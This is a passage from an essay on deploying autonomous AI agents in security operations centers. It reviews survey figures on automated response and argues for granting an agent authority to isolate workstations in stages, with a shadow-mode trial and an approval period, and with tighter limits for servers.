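Security leaders seem more willing than these figures imply. Torq (2026), which sells AI for SOCs, reports that 72% were comfortable with autonomous AI on alerts of medium severity and below, and only 3% wanted human approval for everything. The survey covered more than 450 CISOs and SOC leaders (Torq, *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report*, 2026). But leaders who are comfortable with autonomous AI may not turn it on, and credential theft on a workstation would often be rated above medium severity.

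Full automation was also uncommon in earlier surveys. SANS Institute (2024) found that 16% of respondents had fully automated their response processes. OPSWAT cites a SANS figure of 13% and describes it as a drop. The next edition, *SANS 2026 Detection and Response Survey Report* (2026), is due on December 9.

None of these questions was specifically about isolating workstations, and respondents may not know what their software does. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of CISOs said their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace, which sells autonomous response software, suggests that executives overestimate how much they have deployed. Analysts could also be underestimating it, since Defender can isolate computers by default. The true share of companies with some unattended containment is probably higher than 14%.

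### Attackers won't wait for a trial

The main objection to making an agent earn authority in stages is that intruders keep attacking during the trial. Andress and colleagues, mostly security executives, want companies to adopt machine-speed defense within months. They polled 52 security leaders, who on average rated their organizations' readiness for attacks using the most capable AI models at 4 out of 10.

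This objection is strong for workstations. In the earlier cost example, waiting for approval cost an expected $180,000 per alert and prevented $24 of mistakes. Over a quarter with 20 alerts, the approval stage would cost $3.6 million and prevent $480 of mistakes. Those figures are invented, but even if waiting cost a thousandth as much, approval would still cost more than it saved.

Actions that do little harm if mistaken don't have to start at the lowest level of authority. A tested playbook can isolate workstations on the clearest alerts from the first day. The agent can run in shadow mode alongside it, so the trial delays the response only to attacks that the agent would recognize and the playbook would miss. If the agent shows no serious faults in its first 20 or so cases, the company could skip the approval stage and let it isolate one workstation per incident, at first only at night,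 when approval takes longest.

An agent can't start with as much authority over servers, because mistakes there do far more damage. The company can reduce the harm from delays during the trial by shortening the wait for approval, for example by paying for a night analyst until the agent has a long enough record.
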